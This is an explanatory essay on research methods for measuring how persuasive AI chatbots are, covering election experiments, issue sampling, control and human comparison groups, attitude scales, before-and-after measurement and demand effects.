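A fourth experiment, with 501 people in Massachusetts, concerned a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. One reviewer summarised the shifts as roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. That is several times the effect on preferences between Trump and Harris, as Zaller's account predicts for a question that few people had thought about.

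The Canadian and Polish figures aren't directly comparable to the British average of 9.4 points, though they are similar in size. Each compares two AIs arguing for opposite sides, so it combines the effects of both. In Canada, support for Carney rose by 5.0 points during the pro-Carney conversation. The Canadian and Polish figures are also percentages of people changing their vote, while the British study measured movement on a rating scale. The British researchers had also removed topics about named individuals, so their average provides little evidence about candidates.

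Prior exposure may explain the small American effect, since nearly every American voter had heard a great deal about Trump. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* records other possible reasons. One reviewer suspected that the research design explained some of the gap between countries. The authors agreed that the American AI may have sent a mixed message, because it was told both to win over the other side's supporters and to discourage them from voting. They also pointed to the difference between two-party and multi-party elections. About half the American conversations were about candidates' personal qualities, which moved people less than policy did, while the Canadian and Polish ones were all about policy. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

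The same reviewer questioned letting people discuss the issue they consider most important, because they may hold firmer views on it and it may be closely tied to their party. The authors had expected this choice to produce larger effects, but accepted that it might have made them smaller. Letting people choose the issue also makes topics hard to compare. If the AI persuades people more on healthcare than on immigration, that may be because different kinds of people chose each topic.

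In their signed review, political communication researchers Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu objected to the single scale from Harris at 0 to Trump at 100, because someone at 50 might like both candidates equally, dislike both or not care. The study team replied that answers about vote choice, which included third parties and not voting, had moved by a similar amount. That is a good answer for predicting votes, but it doesn't show whether the AI made people like one candidate more or the other less.

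Another reviewer wanted a correction for the many statistical tests. The researchers first resisted, then added one. Most results remained statistically significant, but a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure did not, and the researchers removed their comments on it. The group of strong opponents had only 99 people. Studies large enough to measure an average effect are often too small to compare people by the strength of their views.

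In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some AIs to avoid facts and evidence, which made them less persuasive. In the Canadian pro-Poilievre conversations, this instruction cut the gain in his vote share from 7.2 points to 2.5. The result supports the British finding about information, but the instruction also prohibited critical thinking and reasoned argument. One reviewer called it "extremely lobotomizing", and in one sample reply the AI compared Carney to a ship's captain and then to a gardener. Because the instruction restricted both facts and reasoning, the experiment shows only their combined effect.

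### Do the strongest believers move most?

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 election should be hard to change, because it is tied to party loyalty and the people who hold it have heard the arguments for years. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited about 1,800 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. An AI discussed each person's own claim and gave reasons to doubt it. In the first experiment, an AI told the comparison group that they were wrong without giving reasons. The second experiment added a group who debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

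Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that fraud had changed the result. Evidence about their own claims lowered the average rating by 3.7 points compared with the bare statement in the first experiment, and by 3.6 points compared with the pet conversation in the second. Most participants still believed that fraud had changed the result, with average ratings in the mid-70s.

The abstract reports that people with the strongest initial beliefs showed the largest decreases, but regression to the mean can produce the same pattern without any persuasion. People who give an unusually high answer once tend to give a lower one the next time, because chance factors, such as a careless click or a bad mood, contributed to the first answer. Those who start at 100, the top of the scale, also cannot move any higher.

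The Canadian election experiment contains an example. Among Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney AI, those who were less than certain to vote became 5.4 points more likely to vote, while those already at 100% became 1.2 points less likely. Lin and colleagues found no clear difference in likelihood of voting between Carney supporters who had talked to the pro-Carney AI and those who had talked to the opposing AI, so the 1.2-point drop may not mean that the pro-Carney AI discouraged anyone from voting.

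The conversations about pets provide the same check on election denial. In that group, each extra point of belief at the start went with only 0.81 extra points at the end. Someone who began 30 points above another participant would therefore finish about 24 points above them. This 6-point narrowing is larger than the average effect of the AI's evidence.

To find out whether strong believers were more persuadable, researchers have to compare them with equally strong believers in a control group. Hopkins and colleagues did this in their supplementary material, and the results do not support the abstract. In one analysis of the first experiment, the AI's evidence worked slightly less well on people who started with stronger beliefs. The second experiment showed no detectable difference. When the researchers instead separated out "die-hards" in the first experiment, belief fell by 4.2 points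 in that group and by 3.3 among the rest, but the margins of error were several times larger than the gap. Hopkins and colleagues conclude in the supplement that the AI's effect did not depend on initial belief.

Differences in how far ratings could fall explain little here. The AI was pushing ratings down, so a person who started at 60 could drop by 60 points and a person who started at 100 could drop by 100, both far more than the 4-point effect.

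Strong believers seem to have moved about as much as weaker ones, which a simple theory of party loyalty would not predict. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, also reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories among people with deeply entrenched views. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* found no such reduction, which it attributed to certainty, moral conviction and party identity. But the AI in that study drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which made it hard to give every participant the same treatment.

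A future study could reduce the problem by measuring belief twice before the conversation. Researchers would use the first answer to sort people into strong and weak believers, and the second as the baseline for measuring change. Much of the random error in the first answer would then be gone before the conversation began.

### How to sample issues

Researchers should first define the set of issues they want to draw conclusions about, then sample from it at random. If they pick issues that seem interesting or easy to argue, the average persuasive effect reflects their choice of issues as much as the model's persuasiveness.

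The number of issues affects the precision of a study's estimate separately from the number of people. Suppose an AI's true effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 5 points. If researchers choose four issues at random, the standard error from the choice of issues is 5 ÷ √4 = 2.5 points. Recruiting another 10,000 people to discuss the same four issues would not reduce this error, but using 40 issues would reduce it to 5 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.8 points.

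But spreading participants over many issues makes it harder to measure persuasion on each one. The second British experiment had about 40 people per issue, which is plenty for an average over hundreds of issues but far too few for any single issue. A good compromise is to group issues in advance by how familiar they are and how closely they follow party lines, then sample enough from each group to compare the groups. At least one group should cover topics on which people are hard to persuade, such as well-known politicians or beliefs tied to party identity. A small pilot survey can measure people's initial views on each issue. Researchers can then have the AI argue for each position with some participants and against it with others, so that the model doesn't look weak merely because a position is already popular.

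A computer should assign the issue, even if participants would prefer to choose. Researchers can still ask participants which issues they care about, then compare those who were assigned an issue they cared about with those who weren't.

The results should include the spread across issues as well as the average. If a model's effects on five issues are 14, 12, 2, 1 and 1 points, the average is 6, but without the first two it is 1.3. Anyone who reads only the average would expect the model to be moderately persuasive on every issue, when it is very persuasive on two and has little effect on the other three.

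Choosing participants takes as much care as choosing issues. A study of election denial that recruits only election deniers can't show how the AI affects undecided people, and a panel of people who enjoy talking to chatbots may overstate its effect on everyone else. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports larger effects among people who trusted AI more. Researchers can set quotas for trust in AI and interest in politics, or measure both and adjust the average effect to match the population they are studying.

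## Choosing what the AI is compared with

A treatment effect is the difference between two groups, so its meaning depends on what the second group did. In the traffic-charge example, the persuasion group averaged 56 and the houseplant group 50. Suppose the researchers add four more groups and tell the AI each participant's age and how they get to work. The table gives invented results.

| Comparison group | Average rating | AI's lead | What the lead measures |
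|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 49 | 7 | Everything about the persuasive chat, including time spent with an AI |
| AI chat about houseplants | 50 | 6 | Discussing the charge with an AI that argues for it |
| Written text with the same arguments and the same tailoring | 53 | 3 | Back-and-forth conversation |
| AI chat about the charge with generic arguments | 55 | 1 | Tailoring to the person |
| Chat with a human campaigner | 54 | 2 | Every difference between the AI and that campaigner |

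A campaign should use the 7-point figure if it would otherwise send nothing, and the 2-point figure if it already pays people to chat with voters.

### Silence, small talk and written messages

A group that receives no message shows what happens if nobody contacts people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some participants argued about the minimum wage with one of four chatbots, while a placebo group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. The difference between such groups includes effects that a chat on any subject would have, such as tiring people. Using a neutral AI chat as the comparison would mostly remove those effects.

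Having the control group chat with an AI about an unrelated topic, rather than read a text, may matter less than it seems. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, gave one control group a six-turn AI chat about board games and another a short text about board games. The two groups' political answers did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the groups.

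Neither group had to think about politics, though. If thinking about a traffic charge for ten minutes makes people like it more, the 6 points measured against the houseplant chat include that effect. Comparing with an AI that discussed the charge even-handedly would remove it, but that chat might itself change some minds.

Researchers compare AI conversations with static text to try to isolate the effect of conversation. In the British study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. But the conversations also contained far more argument than the message. A stricter test would have some participants read the AI's half of another person's conversation, so that they got the same amount of material but no answers to their own objections.

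### Separating tailoring from conversation

Argyle and colleagues designed two experiments to test these components separately. The experiments ran in May 2024 and used GPT-4, with 1,862 American participants in the one on immigration and another 1,819 in the one on controversial topics in schools. GPT-4's arguments opposed the views of everyone who had taken a side. Besides the two board-game groups, there were four treatments: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's background and politics, a six-turn persuasive chat, and a six-turn "motivational interview". In motivational interviewing, a counselling technique, the AI asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The researchers told it not to supply new arguments.

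| Compare | With | To isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Board games | The basic argument |
| Tailored message | Generic message | Tailoring |
| Persuasive chat | Tailored message | Conversation |
| Motivational interview | Persuasive chat | Drawing out reasons instead of giving them |

The third comparison is between the chat and the tailored message because the AI had the participant's background information in both. Comparing the chat with the generic message would have mixed the effect of tailoring with the effect of conversation. The researchers also had a model summarise the main argument each participant saw, and the summaries were similar across the four treatments. If the arguments had been weaker in the chats, that could have hidden a benefit of chatting.

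They predicted that persuasion would rise from the generic message to the tailored one, then the chat, then the interview, but it did not. The treatments generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear difference among the first three. The interview was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on views on immigration.

A finding of "no clear difference" can mean that tailoring and conversation add little, or that the study was too small to detect what they add. Suppose researchers estimate that tailoring adds 0.5 percentage points. If the margin of error is 1.5 points, the plausible range is −1 to 2, which rules out a gain of 3. If the margin is 6 points, the range is −5.5 to 6.5, and the study has shown almost nothing. Argyle and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of 2 points, and a later calculation put the smallest detectable difference at about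 1.5 points. They argue that the usual theories of persuasion predict larger gains than that.

That is fair as a test of those theories, but the limit is high compared with the effects. If a generic message moves people by 3 points and conversation makes it 41% more persuasive, as in the British study, the gain is 1.2 points. The American experiments would probably have missed a gain that small. So the two studies may not disagree about conversation, even though one reports a large benefit and the other none. They agree fairly well on tailoring, since personal information added little in Britain too. The American treatments also lasted only a few seconds to a few minutes.

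Sometimes an experiment lacks the comparison group needed to answer a question. In their experiments on election denial, Hopkins and colleagues tested one AI dialogue tailored to participants' information and another tailored to their values. Both outperformed the controls, with no clear difference between them. But both dialogues addressed the particular fraud claim each participant had described, and no group received a standard debunking chat, so the experiments can't show whether one would have worked as well.

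### Choosing a human opponent

Comparing AI with human persuaders shows whether AI adds anything to existing persuasion, but the answer depends heavily on which people are chosen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote one message, so the average is a poor guide to any one comparison.

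Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with material campaigners might use. Their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, measured support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Some people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some watched a three-minute teacher video that had done well in earlier research, and some watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved support by 0.36 points and the teacher video by 0.35. In a second experiment on three issues, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds outperformed a newer Claude model by 0.06 points.

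Comparing a chatbot with a video advertisement is right for a campaign manager choosing between the two. It's a poor way to find out whether AI argues better than people do, because the chat and the video also differ in length, content and medium, and only the chat lets people reply. If chat is the more persuasive medium, the chatbot could match the video even with weaker arguments.

People may also respond differently depending on whether they think they are talking to a person or an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as hard to persuade, which gave them little reason to argue back.

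Yet Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that called itself human and one that called itself an AI. Their estimate was 0.00 points, with a margin of error of about 0.065, so they could have detected a label effect one-fifth the size of the chatbot's total effect. Tomaino's participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and perhaps labels matter less on immigration because people defend their views on it whoever challenges them. Until that is settled, researchers comparing what AI and humans write should hide the source from participants, while those predicting the effect of a labelled chatbot should label it.

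### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set the most demanding human benchmark so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The fourth measured donations to charity, and there too the AI beat professional canvassers.

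The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by supplying information. The table shows how much more they changed policy attitudes than each group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited from an online panel | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Won through a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
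| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about 1.5 hours of practice chats | 6.0 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week with the issues | 5.9 pp |
| Coached debaters | 43 | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 pp |

The researchers gave the people compared with the AI good reasons to try, because lazy or unprepared opponents would make the AI look better. Experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and also competed for prizes.

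In the first experiment, the debaters got no feedback on how persuasive they had been in their practice chats, and the tournament players learned only whether they had reached the next round. The second experiment added a coaching tool that let debaters review their records and see what the AI would have said at key moments, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

The canvassers were good at persuasion, moving people 6.9 points further than the neutral chat did. The AI moved people 5.9 points further than the canvassers, or about 12.8 points further than the neutral chat. Without the neutral chat, the study would have found the same 5.9-point lead but couldn't have shown whether the canvassers had persuaded anyone. Including the canvassers made it possible to compare the AI's 12.8-point effect with the work of professionals.

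Nineteen canvassers is a small sample, which limits precision just as a small number of issues does. The statistical model accounts for this by treating each persuader as a draw from a larger group. In the first two experiments, skill varied little within each group, with an SD of about 0.7 points. If canvassers vary as little, sampling nineteen of them adds a standard error of only 0.7 ÷ √19 ≈ 0.16 points. The researchers found no individual who beat the AI. These results don't cover persuaders unlike those they recruited, such as politicians or a participant's own friends.

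### The AI at human speed

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 59 words and took 110 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI to the second experiment. Its targets were based on the debaters in the first experiment, who wrote about 51 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply.

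The wait was easy to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a word count. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

ℓ = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the planned sample already collected, and ℓ is the new target. If a model has averaged 61 words halfway through, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring its final average back to 51. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words.

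The AI limited to the debaters' length and pace was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI and had no lead over the coached debaters. Because a computer assigned participants to the two versions, this is strong evidence that the unconstrained AI's lead came from how much it wrote and how fast. Any skill the AI had at choosing arguments or reading people was not enough to beat the debaters when it wrote at their pace.

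The researchers think persuasion depends mainly on the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Constraining the AI lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered those for understanding and enjoyment by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer distinguish the AI's lead from zero.

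The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the evidence that pace does, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Shorter messages also have less room for examples and answers to objections, and participants found the constrained AI more human. The constraint changed length and speed together. Adding one AI that wrote long messages slowly and another that wrote short ones instantly would separate their effects.

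In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. The AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than these conversations, which were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

### Paying the persuader and the target

In the British experiments, only the persuaders stood to gain from the outcome, since participants lost nothing by moving a slider. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both sides. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while the rest chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. For each question, a computer decided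 whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Quiz taken alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude was therefore more helpful than human persuaders when it was honest and more harmful when it was not. The study's main measure, compliance, is how often the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader wanted. It was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with humans. These rates overstate the influence of both, because people who take the quiz alone get most questions right and so would often choose an honest persuader's answer anyway. The solo group provides a baseline for this. But because that group had nobody to chat with, comparing against it can't separate persuasion from the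 effect of spending longer on each question.

Claude's lead over humans in compliance also shrank as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues estimate that the lead started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. A study with one question would have missed the decline.

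A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, had no human persuaders. The researchers compared the model with the humans from the first experiment, on the question types used in both, and found no significant difference in overall compliance. Reusing the earlier human results saves money, but quiz takers were not randomly assigned to a human or an AI persuader. The two groups signed up for different studies and may have differed in how easily they were persuaded.

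Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude won by sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than people did. That explanation doesn't apply to the later British experiments, where the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, so volume might explain its lead. But when the researchers analysed several features of the language together, they found that the extra words did not clearly account for the lead, and they did not count claims.

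### Typing and talking

All these contests between people and chatbots took place in text, which favors the chatbots. A coached debater who wrote 59 words in 110 seconds was writing about 32 words a minute. Speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute, the debater could have said about 275 words, nearly as many as the AI put in a message. An AI on the telephone can't usefully talk much faster than people can listen. If the AI's lead comes from producing more words, much of it could disappear in speech.

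The chat software in the British experiments slowed people further. It blocked pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner can paste in prepared answers. The result therefore applies best to live typing between strangers, which still covers a lot of persuasion, since campaigns now send text messages and argue on social media. Adding a human voice or face might not make up the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

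Little research compares voice-based AI with humans or with text chatbots, according to *The AI's Poker Face* (2026). The largest recent voice experiment compared AI voices with each other. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a team led by Ethan Busby, who also worked on the 2024 tailoring experiments, recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Participants answered three questions each about spending on defence and on aid to the poor, and a computer assigned them one of the two topics for a phone call with an AI.

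Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, adds that the calls lasted two or three minutes and that GPT-4o argued against the participant's view in one of 14 synthetic voices. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. The same instructions produced the arguments whichever voice delivered them. Human callers could not have isolated the effect of voice as well, because men and women tend to differ in wording as well as pitch, and even trained actors struggle to keep their style constant in a live conversation. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports a small penalty for female voices when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes. That result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so a new experiment is needed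 to confirm it.

In a study that compared two AI voices, participants' views moved towards the AI's side after the calls, but this comparison cannot show how a human caller would have done. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI caller, a trained human caller, or an AI caller that talks about an unrelated topic such as houseplants, and keep the calls equally long.

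## Measuring attitudes before and after

To measure attitudes, researchers turn each person's opinion into a number. The wording of a question can change that number as much as an AI does. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, asked 13,163 American adults about spending on poverty. Calling it "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare" raised support by 17 to 20 points out of 100 among people who saw only one of the two wordings. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation. People rated the same figures 5 to 10 points less favourably when the question mentioned the party they opposed.

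Wording alone can't create a false treatment effect if both groups answer the same question. But if the AI spends ten minutes calling the traffic charge a "clean air fee" and the question then uses that phrase, only the persuasion group has learned what it refers to, so that group and the houseplant group aren't answering quite the same question. Researchers should describe the policy in plain terms that neither side coined.

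### Building the scale

Averaging the answers to several questions cancels out some of the noise, or chance error, in any single answer. For the traffic charge, researchers might ask for a rating from 0 to 100 on each of these:

- Do you oppose or support the charge?
- Would the charge be bad or good for the city?
- How likely would you be to vote for it?
- Should driving into the centre stay free? (Researchers subtract this answer from 100.)

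The last question is worded in the opposite direction to catch people who agree with everything. A question about whether the charge would reduce traffic doesn't belong in the average, because someone can believe that it would and still oppose the charge.

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people instead of noise:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

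Suppose people's real opinions have an SD of 20 points and the noise in a single answer has an SD of 15. The variances are 400 and 225, so the reliability is 400 ÷ 625 = 0.64 and the answers have an SD of 25. If the noise in each of the four questions is independent, averaging them cuts the noise variance to 225 ÷ 4 ≈ 56. Reliability rises to 0.88, and the SD of the averaged answer falls to about 21.

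The same 6-point effect is 0.24 SD when attitudes are measured with one question and 0.28 SD when they are measured with four, so the results of two studies that report effects in SDs may differ only because one used a noisier measure.

Researchers also have to choose how many answers to offer. A five-point scale is quick and every option can have a label, but someone who becomes slightly more favourable may still pick the same option. A 0–100 scale can record smaller changes, though many people stick to round numbers, and two people with the same attitude may choose different numbers. To compare results from the two scales, researchers can convert the five options to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot moved support for cheaper college tuition by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, which converts to 9 points out of 100.

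### Turning points into supporters

A campaign can't tell from a rise in the average rating how many supporters it has gained. In this invented example, two chatbots each argue for the traffic charge with the same 100 people, as if those people hadn't talked to the other chatbot. Each chatbot raises 20 people's ratings by 7 points and leaves the other 80 people's ratings unchanged.

| | Before | After chatbot A | After chatbot B |
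|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people near the middle | 45 | 52 | 45 |
| 20 people near the bottom | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 60 people in favour | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average rating | 53 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Share above 50 | 60% | 80% | 60% |

Both chatbots raise the average by 1.4 points. Chatbot A raises support by 20 percentage points and chatbot B doesn't raise it at all.

A five-point scale would reverse the result. If everyone picked the nearest option, the people who moved from 45 to 52 would choose 50 both times, so chatbot A would appear to have had no effect. Those who moved from 10 to 17 would switch from 0 to 25, so chatbot B would appear to have raised the average by 5 points. These rounding errors mostly cancel out in a large sample with ratings spread evenly along the scale, but not when people cluster at a few values.

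If an AI raises everyone's rating by d points, support rises by the share of people who started within d points below the midpoint. A 6-point increase can produce many new supporters on an unfamiliar issue where ratings cluster around 50, but very few on an issue where most ratings are near 0 or 100. Researchers should publish the full distribution of ratings in each group along with the average. They can also ask people directly how they would vote, as Lin and colleagues did in their election experiments.

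Comparing the share of supporters in the persuasion group with the share in the control group is more useful than counting the people who crossed the midpoint. Some people who answer 45 the first time will answer 52 the second time by chance, and others will drift the opposite way. The comparison accounts for chance movement in both directions.

### The case for asking twice

Most of the spread in people's ratings after a chat existed before it. If researchers ask for a rating beforehand, they can remove much of that spread by fitting an equation:

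rating after = a + effect × (1 if assigned to the persuasive chat, 0 if not) + b × rating before

The precision gained by also asking people beforehand depends on the correlation ρ between their two ratings. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the estimated effect, is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.6, so 360 people who answer both times give the same precision as 1,000 who answer only afterwards.

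Researchers long avoided this design because they feared that people would stick to their first answer to look consistent, or would notice the repeated question and guess the study's purpose. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested those fears in six studies that compared the designs directly. Asking twice tended to produce the same effects with much greater precision, and the paper encouraged other researchers to adopt the design. Dozens of studies soon cited it to justify asking twice.

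Jordan and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale, running six well-known survey experiments in three samples and randomly varying whether people answered once or twice. Asking twice shrank the effects by 20% on average, with a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. But it also cut the standard error by 31% to 48% in the experiments that compared separate groups, as most persuasion studies do.

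They still recommend asking twice in most cases, and for a small study that is clearly right. But the advantage disappears as a study grows, because a larger sample reduces chance error and does nothing about shrinkage. Suppose asking twice shrinks the effect by 20% and the standard error by 40%. For the traffic charge, with a true effect of 6 points and an SD of 25, the typical total error would be:

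| Participants | Ask only after | Ask before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |

On these assumptions, asking only afterwards gives a better estimate once the true effect is more than four times its standard error. Asking both before and afterwards is still better for detecting whether there is any effect, because it reduces the noise by more than it reduces the effect.

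It is uncertain whether measured effects shrink in the same way when people talk with an AI. The six experiments used a sentence or two of information or a change of wording, which people may absorb without noticing. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) found that repeated questions produced larger effects with policy arguments, apparently because people took the second question as a chance to revise their answer. A large AI study could settle this by asking a random half of its participants for their views beforehand. Researchers would still have a baseline for that half, which they need if they want the AI to argue against each person's existing view.

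Moving the before and after questions further apart within a survey doesn't seem to prevent effects from shrinking. Jordan and colleagues varied the gap from nothing to about 20 items, and if anything the effects shrank slightly more when the gap was longer. Many people don't remember their first answer. Among those whose answer changed, half said their view had stayed the same. Shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether they had changed, which fits the idea that people try to be consistent. But people were asked this after the treatment, and the treatment affected how many answered correctly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

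Extra questions can also drive people away. Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that the expected gain in precision assumes the design loses no participants.

When researchers convert the effect to SDs, they should divide by the SD of the ratings, not the SD of the changes. If the ratings have an SD of 25 and the before and after ratings correlate at 0.8, the changes have an SD of only about 16, and dividing by that would turn an effect of 0.24 SD into 0.38 SD.

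### Giving each person both conversations

A more radical way to save participants is to give everyone both chats in random order and take a rating after each. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show what goes wrong if the first treatment carries over into the second rating. Averaging the two rounds gives:

estimate = true effect + ½ × (carryover from the control − carryover from the treatment)

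Suppose the persuasive chat adds 6 points, and people who have it first still keep 4 of those points after the houseplant chat. If the houseplant chat has no lasting effect, the estimate is 6 + ½ × (0 − 4) = 4 points, which is 2 points too low however large the sample is.

Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and average the two rounds if it finds none. Liu and Zhang show that this test generally has less power than the simple comparison of first-round ratings, so it can easily miss a carryover large enough to matter. They still endorse the design when researchers have good reason to expect equal carryover in both orders. Researchers studying persuasive chats rarely have such a reason, since a chat that persuades people should still affect their attitudes in the second round.

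### Participants who guess the purpose

A demand effect is a change in answers that happens because participants guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who enjoyed the chat about the traffic charge might add a few points to be helpful. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for this by repeating five published experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and telling a random share of them what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, and some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party.

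If people try to help, the treatment effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis:

added demand = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people told nothing

On average it was indistinguishable from zero, even when the researchers told some people to expect an effect in one direction and others to expect the opposite.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace with many experienced survey takers, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using military force and by 5 points in one about welfare. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference.

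These tests can't rule out that some people had guessed the purpose without being told. The researchers looked at how people who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of one experiment behaved in the next. The effect was 6 points larger among them, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They made up 38% of the sample, so even if the whole gap was a demand effect, it would have inflated the average effect by only 2 or 3 points.

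*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests a less comforting explanation for the null results, that people may fail to please researchers because they barely read the survey. Mummolo and Peterson's data give this some support, since many people couldn't pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it.

### Does this cover a chatbot that argues?

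Mummolo and Peterson's findings apply only in part to AI persuasion studies. In an ordinary survey experiment, participants see one version of a text among many other questions and have to work out what other people saw. Only a third of Mummolo and Peterson's participants guessed the hypothesis unaided. After an AI has argued for a traffic charge for ten minutes, almost anyone can guess why the next question is about the charge. The houseplant group has no such hint, so if everyone in the persuasion group guessed, and guessing added 6 points, demand could account for the entire effect in the traffic-charge example.

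Mummolo and Peterson also expected small demand effects in online surveys because participants never meet a researcher. In a laboratory, participants can infer much about which answers the researcher wants from the researcher's tone and expression. A chatbot restores some of that contact because it responds politely to what people say, and participants may feel rude disagreeing with it afterward. Researchers can reduce this effect by putting the final questions on a separate page and telling participants that the AI won't see their answers.

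However, participants who know what researchers want don't always try to provide it. Mummolo and Peterson's participants usually didn't, and some people resist when they sense pressure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, the opposite of what would happen if participants were trying to help the researchers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a warning before the chat had a similar effect. But a warning also gives participants a hint that the researchers hope they will resist, so part of the reduction could be a demand effect.

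A cash offer gives better evidence than stated opinions about a traffic charge, which people can fake without giving up any money. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book after a chatbot had promoted certain titles, and the researchers then offered them a dollar in its place. Anyone who had picked a book just to go along with the chatbot should have been quick to take the dollar. But people in the persuasion groups valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without a sales pitch.

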